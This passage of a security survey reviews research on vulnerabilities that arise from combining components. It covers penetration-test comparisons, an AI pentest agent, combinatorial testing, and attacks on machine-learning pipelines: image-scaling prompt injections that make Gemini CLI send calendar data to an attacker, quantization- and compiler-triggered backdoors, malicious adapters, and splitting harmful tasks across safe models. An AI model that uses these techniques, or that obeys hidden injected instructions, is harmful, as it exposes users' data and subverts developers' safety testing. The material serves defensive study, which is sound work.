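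Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier team counted every correct alert as a separate vulnerability, which may be why the automated tools look far more productive. In their own study, the automated penetration tests raised about 34 correct alerts for each distinct vulnerability. At that ratio, the 710 finds in OpenEMR would amount to about 21 vulnerabilities. The manual results depended heavily on what the testers looked for. In systematic testing, 58 of the 137 test cases concerned security logging, as did 99 of the 136 flaws found.

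Austin, Holmgreen and Williams concluded that no method found every type of vulnerability and that the tools' findings overlapped little. The 2022 study had a similar result on OpenMRS, a system of almost four million lines of code that clinics and hospitals use in several countries. The testers were five researchers and 63 students on a graduate security course, most of whom had little security experience when the course began.

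| Method | Who applied it | Vulnerabilities | Found by no other method | Student teams' average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | Students and researchers, with 131 test cases | 37 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 62 students, for three hours each | 185 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Automated penetration test | Researchers, with two tools | 23 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | Researchers, with two tools | 823 | 822 | 1.17 |

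The hourly rates come from teams working separately, so they include flaws that several teams found. The four methods found 1,033 distinct vulnerabilities in total, but only 30 turned up under more than one method. Only one turned up under all four, a configuration that revealed sensitive information in server error messages.

Some of this lack of overlap is probably due to differences in how vulnerabilities were counted. The static analysis tools listed 233 functions with weak protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which another website makes a visitor's browser send an unintended request. The automated penetration tests reported the missing protection once, for the whole application. The lack of overlap looks less extreme without static analysis. The other three methods found 211 vulnerabilities in total, of which 30 (14%) were found by at least two methods.

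### A reviewer and a scanner

Finifter and Wagner compared manual source code review with a scanner that had no access to the code in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*. They used material from an earlier contest in which nine professional teams each had 30 hours to build the same website. The site's members take a personality test and then search for people they might like to meet.

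Finifter reviewed all nine versions, about 21,000 lines in total, in 26 hours and found 71 vulnerabilities. The scanner, PortSwigger's Burp Suite Professional, found 39. Finifter and the scanner both found 19 of the same vulnerabilities, so the total was 91.

Almost all of this modest overlap comes from one version of the site, which accounts for 18 of the 19 vulnerabilities that both methods found. That version had no protection against cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. In the other eight versions, Finifter and the scanner found 58 vulnerabilities between them, but only one in common.

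The study gives a minimum for how many flaws each method missed, but the overlap between the methods doesn't give a believable estimate of the total. Ecologists use such an overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the two methods were independent and every flaw were equally easy to find, the nine versions would contain about 71 × 39 ÷ 19 = 146 flaws, including 55 that neither method found. But leaving out the version that had no scripting protection raises the estimate to 41 × 18 ÷ 1 = 738 for the remaining eight. The assumptions also fail, because the scanner found none of the flaws that affected a whole application, such as insecure password storage.

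Finifter missed 20 flaws that the scanner found. Eight resembled others he had found in the same version, so he evidently knew what to look for and overlooked them. Another eight were in the frameworks, the ready-made libraries on which the teams built their sites, and he had not reviewed that code. The last four did not resemble any he had found. The framework flaws show what a reviewer can miss by stopping at the edge of a component, but they may still be ordinary defects that a review of the frameworks would have found.

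### Ten professionals on a live network

A working network has many more connections than a single application. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals to attack a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines while people were using it. Each had up to ten hours of active work over four days.

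Together, the testers found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Each person made between 3 and 13 valid finds, for a total of 69, so an average of 1.4 people found each vulnerability. Most of the group found the same two, but usually only one or two people found each of the others. A client who had hired only one of the two most productive testers would have learned of 13 of the 49 vulnerabilities.

The researchers also tested ARTEMIS, a system they had built in which a language model directs a team of AI agents. The better of its two configurations submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and placed second overall, behind one of the professionals. It used models from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

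ARTEMIS and the professionals missed different vulnerabilities, partly because they operated computers differently. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run code on a Windows machine through a web page for controlling it remotely. ARTEMIS struggled with the page's graphical interface and reported only minor misconfigurations there. But ARTEMIS, working from the command line, broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into, because their browsers would not load the server's outdated page.

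### Whether anyone counted interactions

None of these studies breaks down its main results by whether a vulnerability needed more than one component. Elder and colleagues sorted vulnerabilities by weakness type, by OWASP's ten categories of risk and by severity. Finifter and Wagner used seven classes, such as SQL injection, and Lin and colleagues scored severity and technical complexity. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams reported that systematic manual testing found the most design flaws, but a design flaw can involve just one component, such as a login page that allows unlimited guesses.

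The rules for counting vulnerabilities can also hide the fact that some are dangerous in combination. Suppose one part of a program stores a visitor's script without checking it, and another part displays it in a way that makes it run. A person testing the program would see one attack, but a static analysis tool might raise two alerts. Elder and colleagues count two vulnerabilities as distinct if developers can fix them independently, and they count the unsafe storage even if nobody has found a place where the script runs. This is sensible for a list of repairs, but the list does not record which flaws were dangerous together. Lin and colleagues add up points for individual vulnerabilities, so a combination adds points only if it raises the rating of one of them.

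The experiments also excluded some connections, as scope agreements can. The copy of OpenMRS had no mail server, so the testers dropped a requirement about attacks through mail systems. The rules for the university network put outside suppliers and cloud providers off limits.

The low overlap is good evidence that any single method misses many vulnerabilities. It is not evidence that the methods miss interaction vulnerabilities in particular, because the figures could be the same if every missed flaw were an ordinary defect. Exploratory testers may even be relatively good at finding interaction vulnerabilities, since they are free to follow data from one part of a system to another.

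Researchers could narrow this gap with little effort by applying the replacement test to each entry in the data from earlier studies. Finifter and Wagner have published their data, and Elder and colleagues planned to release theirs once the flaws were safely mitigated. In a stronger experiment, researchers would plant known interaction vulnerabilities and ordinary defects in the same system, then compare the share of each that testers find.

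### Testers already chain weaknesses

Combining weaknesses is arguably the point of penetration testing. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-driven penetration testing, defines the job similarly, as linking minor findings into a demonstrated attack. The professionals on the university network worked this way. They got in through SQL injection, outdated server software and weak or default passwords, then used the credentials they found to gain further access where they could. After finding a weakness, the best of them tended to investigate further, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on.

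The objection is correct about exploit chains, and penetration testers do not look at components only in isolation. But each of those chains began with a recognisable weakness, and an interaction vulnerability like the one in the mail assistant may not include one. A tester then has to suspect the combination before finding anything to report.

Noumi and colleagues argue that running static and dynamic tools without linking their results misses every vulnerability that only the linked results would reveal. Their model divides a system's weaknesses into four separate groups, each of which only one kind of testing can discover. A team that skips one kind can therefore find only the weaknesses in the other three groups. This conclusion follows from how they define the groups, and they do not measure the size of the group that requires linked results.

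Time, as well as skill, limits what a penetration test can find. Lin and colleagues note that most tests last one to two weeks, which is longer than their experiment allowed but still short for a large network. Even a tester who is very good at chaining vulnerabilities can try only some of the possible chains in that time.

### How many conditions have to coincide

Research on ordinary software gives some idea of how many conditions must hold at once to cause a failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the number is two. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted these conditions in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared the results with earlier ones.

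The NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) collects the figures for six kinds of software. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures that occur with the stated number of conditions or fewer.

| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
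| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security software | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted errors) | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in these sets needed more than six conditions. Network security software had the smallest reported share of failures that needed only one condition, and 38% of its failures needed at least three. By contrast, the guide reports that 93% of 3,045 publicly recorded vulnerabilities that let an attacker make a service unavailable needed only one condition. This set is not directly comparable with the network security set, which covers many kinds of failure in one type of software rather than a single kind of vulnerability across many products.

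All these figures leave out failures that nobody noticed or could explain. The medical device figures, for example, cover only 109 of 342 recalls because the other reports lacked enough detail. A failure that needs ten unusual conditions is less likely to occur and harder to describe when it does.

A condition is also different from a component. The microwave's two conditions could both belong to one small program, while HTTP request smuggling needs two servers, although a single badly formed message can trigger it. So the percentages cannot be converted into a share of interaction vulnerabilities, but they do suggest that testing only pairs of conditions is often not enough. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite a study of planning software for a NASA spacecraft in which testing every pair of input values found over 80% of two types of bug, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and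 the interfaces.

### Combinatorial testing

If nearly every failure is caused by a combination of only a few conditions, testers can aim to cover every small combination instead of every possible input. This method is called combinatorial testing. For example, three switches that can each be off (0) or on (1) have eight possible settings, but four tests (000, 011, 101 and 110) cover every combination of values for every pair of switches. A set of tests with this property is called a covering array.

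A panel with 34 such switches has about 17 billion settings, yet 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, because each test covers one combination for each of the 5,984 groups of three. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of parameters, v is the number of values each can take and t is the size of the combinations. Adding parameters therefore requires few extra tests, while adding values or testing larger combinations requires many more.

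Testers can also cover the order of events. A sequence covering array is a set of tests that includes every order of any t events, though other events may come between them. For pairs, two tests are enough, one that runs all the events in some order and one that runs them in reverse. The NIST guide describes a system in which people had to connect several devices by hand. There were about 7,000 valid orders for connecting them, and the final test plan had 19 tests.

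NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several studies, covering combinations of four to six values found every fault that exhaustive testing did. It adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

### Fifty tools

An AI agent with 50 tools can call them in 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 different chains of three distinct tools. If two testers have 160 working hours between them over two weeks, and each chain takes ten minutes to test, they can try 960 chains, or less than 1% of the total.

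According to the NIST guide, 34 tests cover every order of any three events out of 50, so the large number of possible orders is not an obstacle by itself. But each test runs through all 50 events, and the tester must be able to trigger them in a chosen order. In an agent, the model usually chooses the tool calls. An attack may also require one tool's output to reach the next tool intact, which could fail if many unrelated calls come between them.

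The number of test cases also depends on the inputs each tool accepts. If each tool accepts ten different kinds of input, 117,600 three-tool chains become 117.6 million cases. Covering arrays reduce that number, but someone still has to choose the ten kinds, and there is no obvious list for a tool that reads ordinary text.

A model's behaviour can also vary from one run to the next. If a planted instruction works in 0.5% of attempts, as in the earlier example, a tester would need 598 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Repeating each of the 34 tests that often would take more than 20,000 runs. The tester also needs a way to recognise a success, which can be harder than noticing a crash because an agent that sends the wrong file to the wrong person may appear to be working normally.

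Testers have far fewer chains to test if they know how data moves through the system. Suppose that 6 of the 50 tools read text that strangers can write, 10 others open private data and 4 others send data outside the company. A thief would need one tool of each kind, in that order, which leaves 6 × 10 × 4 = 240 chains. Testing them all would take 40 hours at ten minutes each. ChainFuzzer, a tool for testing agents, similarly uses data flow to select chains, and attack graphs narrow the search in a network by including only the steps that known rules allow.

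A small trial with ARTEMIS also suggests that knowing where to look is a large part of finding vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues took four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave one configuration of the system different amounts of help. It found three with the most detailed hints and one with only the name of the machine. Because it found each of the four at some level of help, the researchers concluded that its main difficulty was recognising the vulnerabilities, not exploiting them.

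Data-flow maps also have gaps. If every tool's output goes into the model's context, a map that shows only which data can reach which tool rules out almost no routes, so testers have to narrow the search by looking at what each tool is permitted to read and do. A map may also omit routes that nobody thought to document, such as the full buffer that revealed a secret bit to Louie and Dewey. Outside testers who start with only a list of network addresses cannot draw the map unless the client gives them the list of tools and permissions.

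## Laboratory attacks on models combined with filters, preprocessors and converters

Researchers who build a pipeline know every connection in it, so they can observe what happens when acceptable components are combined. Since 2019 they have done this with models and ordinary filters, image scalers, compilers and programs that shrink a model to fit on a smaller computer. In most of these experiments, the model and the other component would each have passed a separate test.

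A successful laboratory attack, like the counterexamples from theory, proves that a mechanism is real, but not that it is common in deployed systems or that anyone exploits it. The attack's success rate is specific to the experimental set-up, because the researchers usually chose the targets, the data and how much the attacker knew.

### Duplicates in the training data

The founding study on privacy is *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023). By its definition, a privacy side channel lets an attacker learn much more by probing the system around a model than by probing the model alone. The study found side channels in input preprocessing and in filters on training data, outputs and users' queries.

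Most of their attacks perform membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, membership alone reveals that someone was a patient there.

Developers remove duplicates from training data partly to protect privacy, because models memorise repeated examples more readily. But deduplication also means that whether one example is kept can depend on another. An attacker who can add pictures to a collection before training can use this to infer whether it already contains a certain photograph. The attacker adds an identical copy with a wrong label. If the original is there, software that deletes every copy of a duplicate removes both. Otherwise, the mislabelled copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. The attacker then checks how confident the trained model is in that label.

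Debenedetti and colleagues tested this attack on 250 targets from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. With its threshold set to wrongly flag only one absent image in 10,000, the attack identified 98% of the images that were present. Without deduplication, the best earlier attack identified 6.3%.

Many developers also remove near-duplicates, often keeping one copy from each group. To attack this kind of filter, the attacker adds several altered images that each count as duplicates of the target but not of each other. The filter keeps all the altered images if the target is absent, but only one image from the whole group if the target is present. In the experiment, the software treated two images as duplicates if their similarity score was at least 0.9, and the altered images scored about 0.9 against the target and 0.81 against one another. With eight altered images, the attack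 identified 90.4% of the targets at the same false alarm rate.

### Deduplication before differentially private training

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what a finished model can reveal about any one training example. Like noninterference, it compares two cases, one with the example and one without. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one example, let M(D) be the model that training on D produces, and let S be any set of possible models. Training is differentially private if

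Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

δ is a small allowance for failure, set at 0.00001 in the experiment. A smaller ε means more privacy. If δ is ignored, an ε of 1 means that seeing the model can multiply the odds that the example was present by at most 2.7.

Debenedetti and colleagues used DP-SGD, a common training method that caps each example's influence on each step and adds random noise. They put 256 near-duplicates of one target image into the collection and deduplicated it with the default settings of a popular open-source package. They trained 128 models, some with the target in the original collection and some without, then attacked the models to find the smallest ε consistent with what leaked.

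| ε guaranteed for the training step | Minimum ε measured for the whole pipeline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

An ε of 7.5 allows the odds to rise about 1,800-fold. The true figures could be higher, because a better attack might extract more.

The differential privacy guarantee fails because it covers a change of one example in the data that reaches the training step, whereas removing the target from the original collection changes 256 examples after deduplication. Differential privacy still gives a bound for 256 changes, but ε rises from 1 to 256, which is no protection in practice.

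An auditor who attacked only the training step, with a fixed dataset, would have found nothing wrong, because the analysis of DP-SGD is correct and the researchers' code had no relevant bug. An auditor who tested the deduplicator would have looked for remaining duplicates and found none.

The replacement test also gives a fairly clear answer if the developer switches to exact deduplication, which deletes only identical images, and removes every copy. Adding one image to the collection can then change the result by at most one image. A new image is kept, a second copy causes both to be deleted, and a third changes nothing because the other two would be deleted anyway. The guarantee for the training step therefore holds for the whole pipeline. This reasoning does not cover text, where developers often delete repeated passages instead of whole documents, so one long document can alter many others.

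The researchers who found this result do not take it as a reason to stop deduplicating. They argue that leaving duplicates in would cause worse leaks, and *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) still describes deduplication as particularly effective and practical for reducing memorisation. These positions are reasonable because deduplication reduces what a model memorises in ordinary circumstances, while the attack needs someone who can add to the training data and already has a copy of the record in question. However, a developer who advertises a value of ε should calculate it for the data as collected, before deduplication.

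### Filters that block training data

Some language models have an output filter that prevents them from repeating their training data word for word. If the filter is perfect, any sequence that passes through it was not in the training data. An attacker can also test whether a specific sequence was in the training data by giving the model a context that makes that sequence overwhelmingly likely to come next. If the model still doesn't produce it, the filter probably blocked it, so the sequence was probably in the training data.

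Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with such a filter. They took pieces of code that programmers had added to a popular open-source project on known dates, and checked which ones Copilot could reproduce with the filter on. It could reproduce all the sampled code from after October 2021, so GitHub had probably last collected training data then. Other models from OpenAI had the same cut-off date. The method gave some wrong answers for older code, possibly because Copilot's filter appeared to look for approximate matches.

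In a second experiment, the researchers built a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, and added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter's list of forbidden text. They never trained the models on these keys. By guessing each key piece by piece and observing what the filter blocked, they recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries to the model.

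No test of the model alone could have extracted the keys, because the model did not contain them. The filter would also have passed a test on its own, since it never let a forbidden sequence through. But the interaction is less clearly the cause here than with deduplication. Any filter that fully meets the requirement lets users infer that the text it allows was not in the training data, so part of the leak follows from the requirement itself. A filter that also blocked a good deal of other text would at least make it unreliable to infer that blocked text was in the training data, but it would make the model less useful.

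The Copilot experiment showed the leak in a product with millions of users, although the exposed data was already public. The key extraction was simulated with older models. Neither attack depends on a programming error that a later version would probably fix, so a new product with the same kind of filter needs its own test.

Query filters can leak what other users have submitted. One defence against attacks on image classifiers stores a fingerprint of every image users upload and rejects new images that closely resemble stored ones. This stops attackers because they usually need to submit many slight variations of the same image. However, anyone can upload an image and learn from a rejection that somebody else probably uploaded it first. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated 1,000 user uploads, mixed them with 1,000 other images, and told the two groups apart without error. Keeping a separate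 record for each user would close the leak, but an attacker could then avoid detection by using many accounts.

Exploiting some of the side channels takes too many queries to worry most developers. The researchers recovered the entire vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, by exploiting the limit on how much text it can process at once. This took about 820 million queries, and the vocabulary was already public.

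### Image scaling

Many AI products shrink large images before passing them to a model. Shrinking an image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 turns each block of 64 pixels into one. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 63. Someone who controls the copied pixels, about 1.6% of the large image, therefore controls the whole of the small one. Other methods blend several pixels but give some more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate on those.

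Xiao and colleagues described "camouflage attacks" on image scaling in 2019, and in 2020 Quiring and colleagues studied how these attacks work and how to prevent them. The usual aim was to make a vision system recognise the wrong object or scene. The attacks mattered most for older systems that required every image to be the same size.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, adapted image-scaling attacks to deliver prompt injections. In its main demonstration, a user gives a harmless-looking image to the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The software shrinks the image, which reveals text that was not visible at full size. The model follows the instructions in the text and uses Zapier, a connected service, to send the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. The assistant did not ask the user for permission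 because the default configuration for Zapier's MCP server approved every tool call.

Trail of Bits also demonstrated image scaling attacks on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. It first had to identify how each system shrank images, because software libraries implement the same method differently.

These demonstrations worked on real products, so they are better evidence about deployed systems than a laboratory experiment on a model. But the company reports no success rates and no victims. The researchers who listed the products were also looking for vulnerable ones, so the list cannot be used to estimate what share of products are vulnerable.

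The scaler followed its formula correctly, and the instruction appeared only after it shrank the image. A tester who gave the full-size image straight to the model would have found no instruction, and a person who inspected the file would have seen nothing suspicious. Vertex AI Studio made the problem harder to notice by displaying the large image while the model received the small one. Testing the model with the small image would have shown that it follows text in pictures, but not that an innocent-looking upload could contain such text.

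Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, or at least showing users exactly what the model receives. Limiting upload size removes the hidden text without changing the model, so it satisfies the replacement test. It doesn't stop visible instructions in images, so the company considers requiring confirmation before sensitive tool calls the stronger defence.

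Later experiments suggest that the attack is more adaptable but also show some of its limits. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) repeatedly adjusted each image in response to the target model's answers. They report success in 84.5% of attempts across several scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for attacks that used a fixed image.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, took a different approach. They generated textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, with words worked into the pattern. An attempt succeeded if a model did not report the words at 512 × 512 pixels but did report them after the researchers had shrunk the image. They tried 300 images on four commercial models, and the average success rate fell steeply as the smaller image got larger:

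| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The models also read the words much more often than they acted on them. When the researchers put the images on web pages, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases and took a related harmful action in 4%. An agent running on GPT-4o reported it in 30.33% and took a related harmful action in 3.67%. Out of 300 cases per model, Gemini took 12 harmful actions, compared with 7 in the baseline runs, and GPT-4o took 11, compared with 5. These differences are too small to show much about how often such an attack would succeed against either agent.

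A product that never shrinks images below 336 × 336 pixels would be fairly safe from this attack, but not necessarily from the one that Trail of Bits demonstrated, which manipulates individual pixels to suit a known scaling method.

Zhao and colleagues tried blurring, compression and three other ordinary image treatments on a separate set of images, but none helped. The attack succeeded 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 68% on untreated images. They had better results with ScaleGuard, which compares the large image with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text consistently appears only in the smaller ones. ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15% when the researchers retrained the attack to evade it. It rejected none of 110 harmless images, but it has to examine ten versions of every upload.

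This can probably happen in steps other than scaling. The abstract of the 2025 Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* extends the concern to audio processing and to dithering, a method of showing an image with fewer colours.

### Quantization

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so the model fits on a cheaper or smaller computer. A simple version rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, so every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different full-size models therefore become the same quantized model.

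To exploit quantization, an attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then works out how far each weight can move without changing its quantized value. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well while keeping every weight within that range. The published model passes its tests but misbehaves once someone quantizes it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can have the same quantized form and still behave differently at full precision. Testing the full-precision model therefore cannot guarantee that the quantized one will behave well.

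Egashira and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on language models in 2024, against simple rounding methods. It was unclear whether the most popular methods were also vulnerable, because they choose their step sizes by optimising over whole blocks of weights, which makes the permitted ranges impractical to calculate exactly. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) estimated the ranges instead and showed that the attack works on GGUF, a family of formats people use to run models on ordinary computers.

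In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a public model from Meta, to write insecure code when quantized to any of nine GGUF formats. At full precision, an automated checker found no vulnerabilities in any of the attacked model's code samples, while only 71.5% of the original model's samples passed. After quantization, between 11.3% and 44.4% of the attacked model's samples passed, depending on the format. A user who compared the security of the two models' code at full precision would therefore have preferred the malicious one. The attack could also insert advertising. In a version aimed at one common four-bit format, the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's rose from 0.6% to 86.9%.

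Egashira and colleagues count more than 70,000 shared models in GGUF formats of the type they attacked, with over 100 million downloads. These figures measure how many people could encounter such an attack, not how many of the shared models, if any, are malicious.

The person who converts the model may be honest. Volunteers often quantize a newly published model and upload the result for others, using a program that works as documented. The attack also satisfies the replacement test, because the model behaves well at full precision.

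Dardini and colleagues later extended the attack to translation models in a military scenario. At full precision, their models translated between English and Ukrainian with no measured confusion of friend and enemy, but after quantization they swapped the two in up to 85.02% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the regular wording of their synthetic messages may have made the corruption easier to teach. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops another way to train such models, again for an attacker who has no control over the model once it is public.

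A simple defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which pushes many of them out of the ranges the attacker relied on. Egashira and colleagues found that this restored the original level of code security. However, the right amount of noise differed about tenfold between two models, and too much made them less capable. Users would have to find the right amount for each model by experiment.

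### A trusted model with a stranger's adapter

In those attacks the attacker supplies the whole model, so a user can avoid them by downloading models only from a trusted source. This precaution is not enough if the user also installs an adapter, a small file of additional weights that specialises a model for one task. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that a malicious adapter can compromise a model the attacker has not tampered with.

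Quantizing a model changes each weight slightly, and the attacker can calculate these changes in advance because the model is public. The researchers trained the adapter to behave normally with the original weights and to switch its decision on certain inputs when the weights have changed in the predicted pattern. They tested the attack on three tasks, each with a different public model, and compared the malicious adapter with a published harmless one. The table gives the share of targeted inputs that produced the attacker's chosen decision.

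| Task and attacker's aim | Attacked adapter, full precision | Attacked adapter, five 4-bit methods | Harmless adapter, same methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation: label unsafe requests safe | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% | 6.7–10.0% |
| Finance: label negative news neutral | 1.3% | 94.3–100% | 0–4.3% |
| Tool selection: call a different function | 0% | 88.0–97.6% | 0% |

This is a particularly clear example of an interaction vulnerability, because the failure appears only when this adapter is combined with the quantized model. The base model is sound, the adapter passes tests on the full-precision model, and the quantized model works properly with a harmless adapter. Inspecting the adapter's weights would not have revealed the problem either, since their overall statistics were almost the same as those of the harmless adapter.

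The attacker also does not need to know exactly how the victim will quantize the model. The attack succeeded on 24.7% to 99.7% of targeted inputs with settings that the researchers had kept out of training, and on 40.3% to 77.8% with other 4-bit software. With an 8-bit method, which changes the weights less, it succeeded on 12% to 16%.

Li and colleagues propose an audit in which the user runs the same labelled test questions through the adapter twice, first with the full-precision model and then with the quantized model that will go into service. In each group of questions, the audit counts the answers that changed from right to wrong and rejects the adapter if their share exceeds a set tolerance. The audit caught the attacked adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and wrongly rejected the harmless adapter in at most 4%.

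The results depend on the choice of groups and tolerances. The moderation test used 60 questions per group and a tolerance of 12.5%, so it took at least eight new errors to reject an adapter. If an attacker targeted a subject that made up a tenth of the unsafe requests, about six of the 60 questions would concern it, and the adapter could pass even if it got all six wrong. The tolerance was 50% for the other two tasks. A user who knows which mistakes would be most damaging can put the questions that test for them in a separate group.

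### Compilation

A deep learning compiler translates a model into fast code for a particular processor, and it may reorder calculations to save time. Computers round the result of each step, so the order can affect the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured the differences between the outputs of original and compiled models for three compilers. The largest differences ranged from about one in a million to one in a trillion, and each compiled model gave the same answers as its original on all 100 random inputs tested. Developers who run this kind of check would reasonably conclude that compilation is safe.

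The researchers then built image classifiers with a hidden weakness. They placed a threshold inside each model so precisely that the tiny numerical difference introduced by compilation determines whether the signal crosses it. A small pattern in the corner of an image has no effect before compilation, but afterwards it activates a previously inactive part of the model, which then outputs the attacker's chosen label.

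Across six classifiers, three compilers and two types of processor, the trigger pattern worked no better than random guessing before compilation. After compilation, it worked on at least 96.6% of images, and usually on all of them. The compiled and uncompiled models agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary images. Four programs designed to detect hidden triggers gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models.

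The compilers were official, unmodified versions, and switching compilers can remove the problem. When the researchers tuned an attack for one compiler on a graphics processor, it worked on 99.79% of images with that setup but on only about 11% with each of five other combinations of compiler and processor, roughly the rate of random guessing.

The researchers also looked for similar behaviour in 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and found what they call natural triggers in 31. This is the study's only result on models nobody had tampered with. The search started by altering images until the model scored two labels almost equally, so that a tiny numerical change could switch the label. It looked for any change of label, whether or not an attacker would want it. The result therefore shows that compilation can change the outputs of popular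 models, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could exploit this.

Retraining the attacked classifiers helped only partly. In three of them, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to 24.4%, 18.4% and 4.8%, compared with roughly 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models. Formal verification of compilers does not yet solve the problem, because existing tools look for logical errors, and the rounding differences are not logical errors. The most direct safeguard is again to test the compiled version, although the tester would still have to find the right trigger.

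### Combinations of safe models

The other component can also be a second model, and the attacker can be the person who connects the two. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines attackers who divide a harmful task into parts. They give the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but openly harmful parts to a weaker model with few safeguards.

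In experiments, combining a capable model with a less capable one produced vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The capable model never has to produce anything malicious, so even perfect refusal training would not prevent this misuse.

Each model passes its own misuse test, one because it refuses harmful requests and the other because it lacks the ability to carry them out. The second model is safe only until the user finds help with the difficult parts. In terms of the capability hypergraphs described earlier, each model has one of the two capabilities that the harmful result requires.

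The success rates are for models from 2024. Each new model from any developer creates new pairs, so a developer's combined test results go out of date even if its own model never changes.

Developers also have fewer remedies here than in the other cases. A company can test the quantized version of its model or stop shrinking images because it controls both components, but it cannot inspect a connection that exists only on someone else's computer. It may see only ordinary requests. Jones and colleagues recommend that red teams test models in combination with others. A red team could pair its own model with the weaker models available at the time and measure how much it adds to what they can already do.

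## Experiments on agents that combine tools or other agents

In most of the pipelines described so far, data takes the same route every time. An agent's data flow is harder to map because the model chooses its tools as it works, so one request may connect two tools that the previous request did not. Some researchers have searched existing agents for dangerous sequences of tool calls. Others have kept the model fixed and varied the number of agents sharing the work or which of them can communicate.

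### From a web search to a running program

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent uses four tools:

1. A search tool returns the web address of a likely patch.
2. A download tool fetches the text at that address.
3. A file tool saves the text as a script.
4. A code tool runs the script.

The model passes data directly between the first two tools by copying the address from the search result into its call to the download tool. The last two tools are linked indirectly, since the file tool stores the text under a name and the code tool later opens whatever is stored there. Agents can also pass data through database records, caches and search indexes.

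If a stranger wrote the patch, their program now runs on the agent's computer, even though all four tools worked as documented. A tester who sent hostile input to each tool separately would find that the code tool runs code, as it is meant to. Someone who inspected only the final call would also miss the danger, because the call identifies the file by name and contains none of the stranger's text. Making the code tool refuse to run files that came from the web would stop the attack without changes to the other three tools.

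### How ChainFuzzer finds a chain

ChainFuzzer is a fuzzer, a program that tests other software by generating many inputs and checking how the software responds. It starts with the dangerous operations and works backwards to avoid trying every sequence of tools.

It first searches each tool's source code for calls that run system commands or program code, send network requests, query databases or fill in templates. It keeps a tool only if the tool's input can affect one of these calls, which excludes tools that always run the same command. Of the 998 tools in 20 open-source applications, 199 passed this check.

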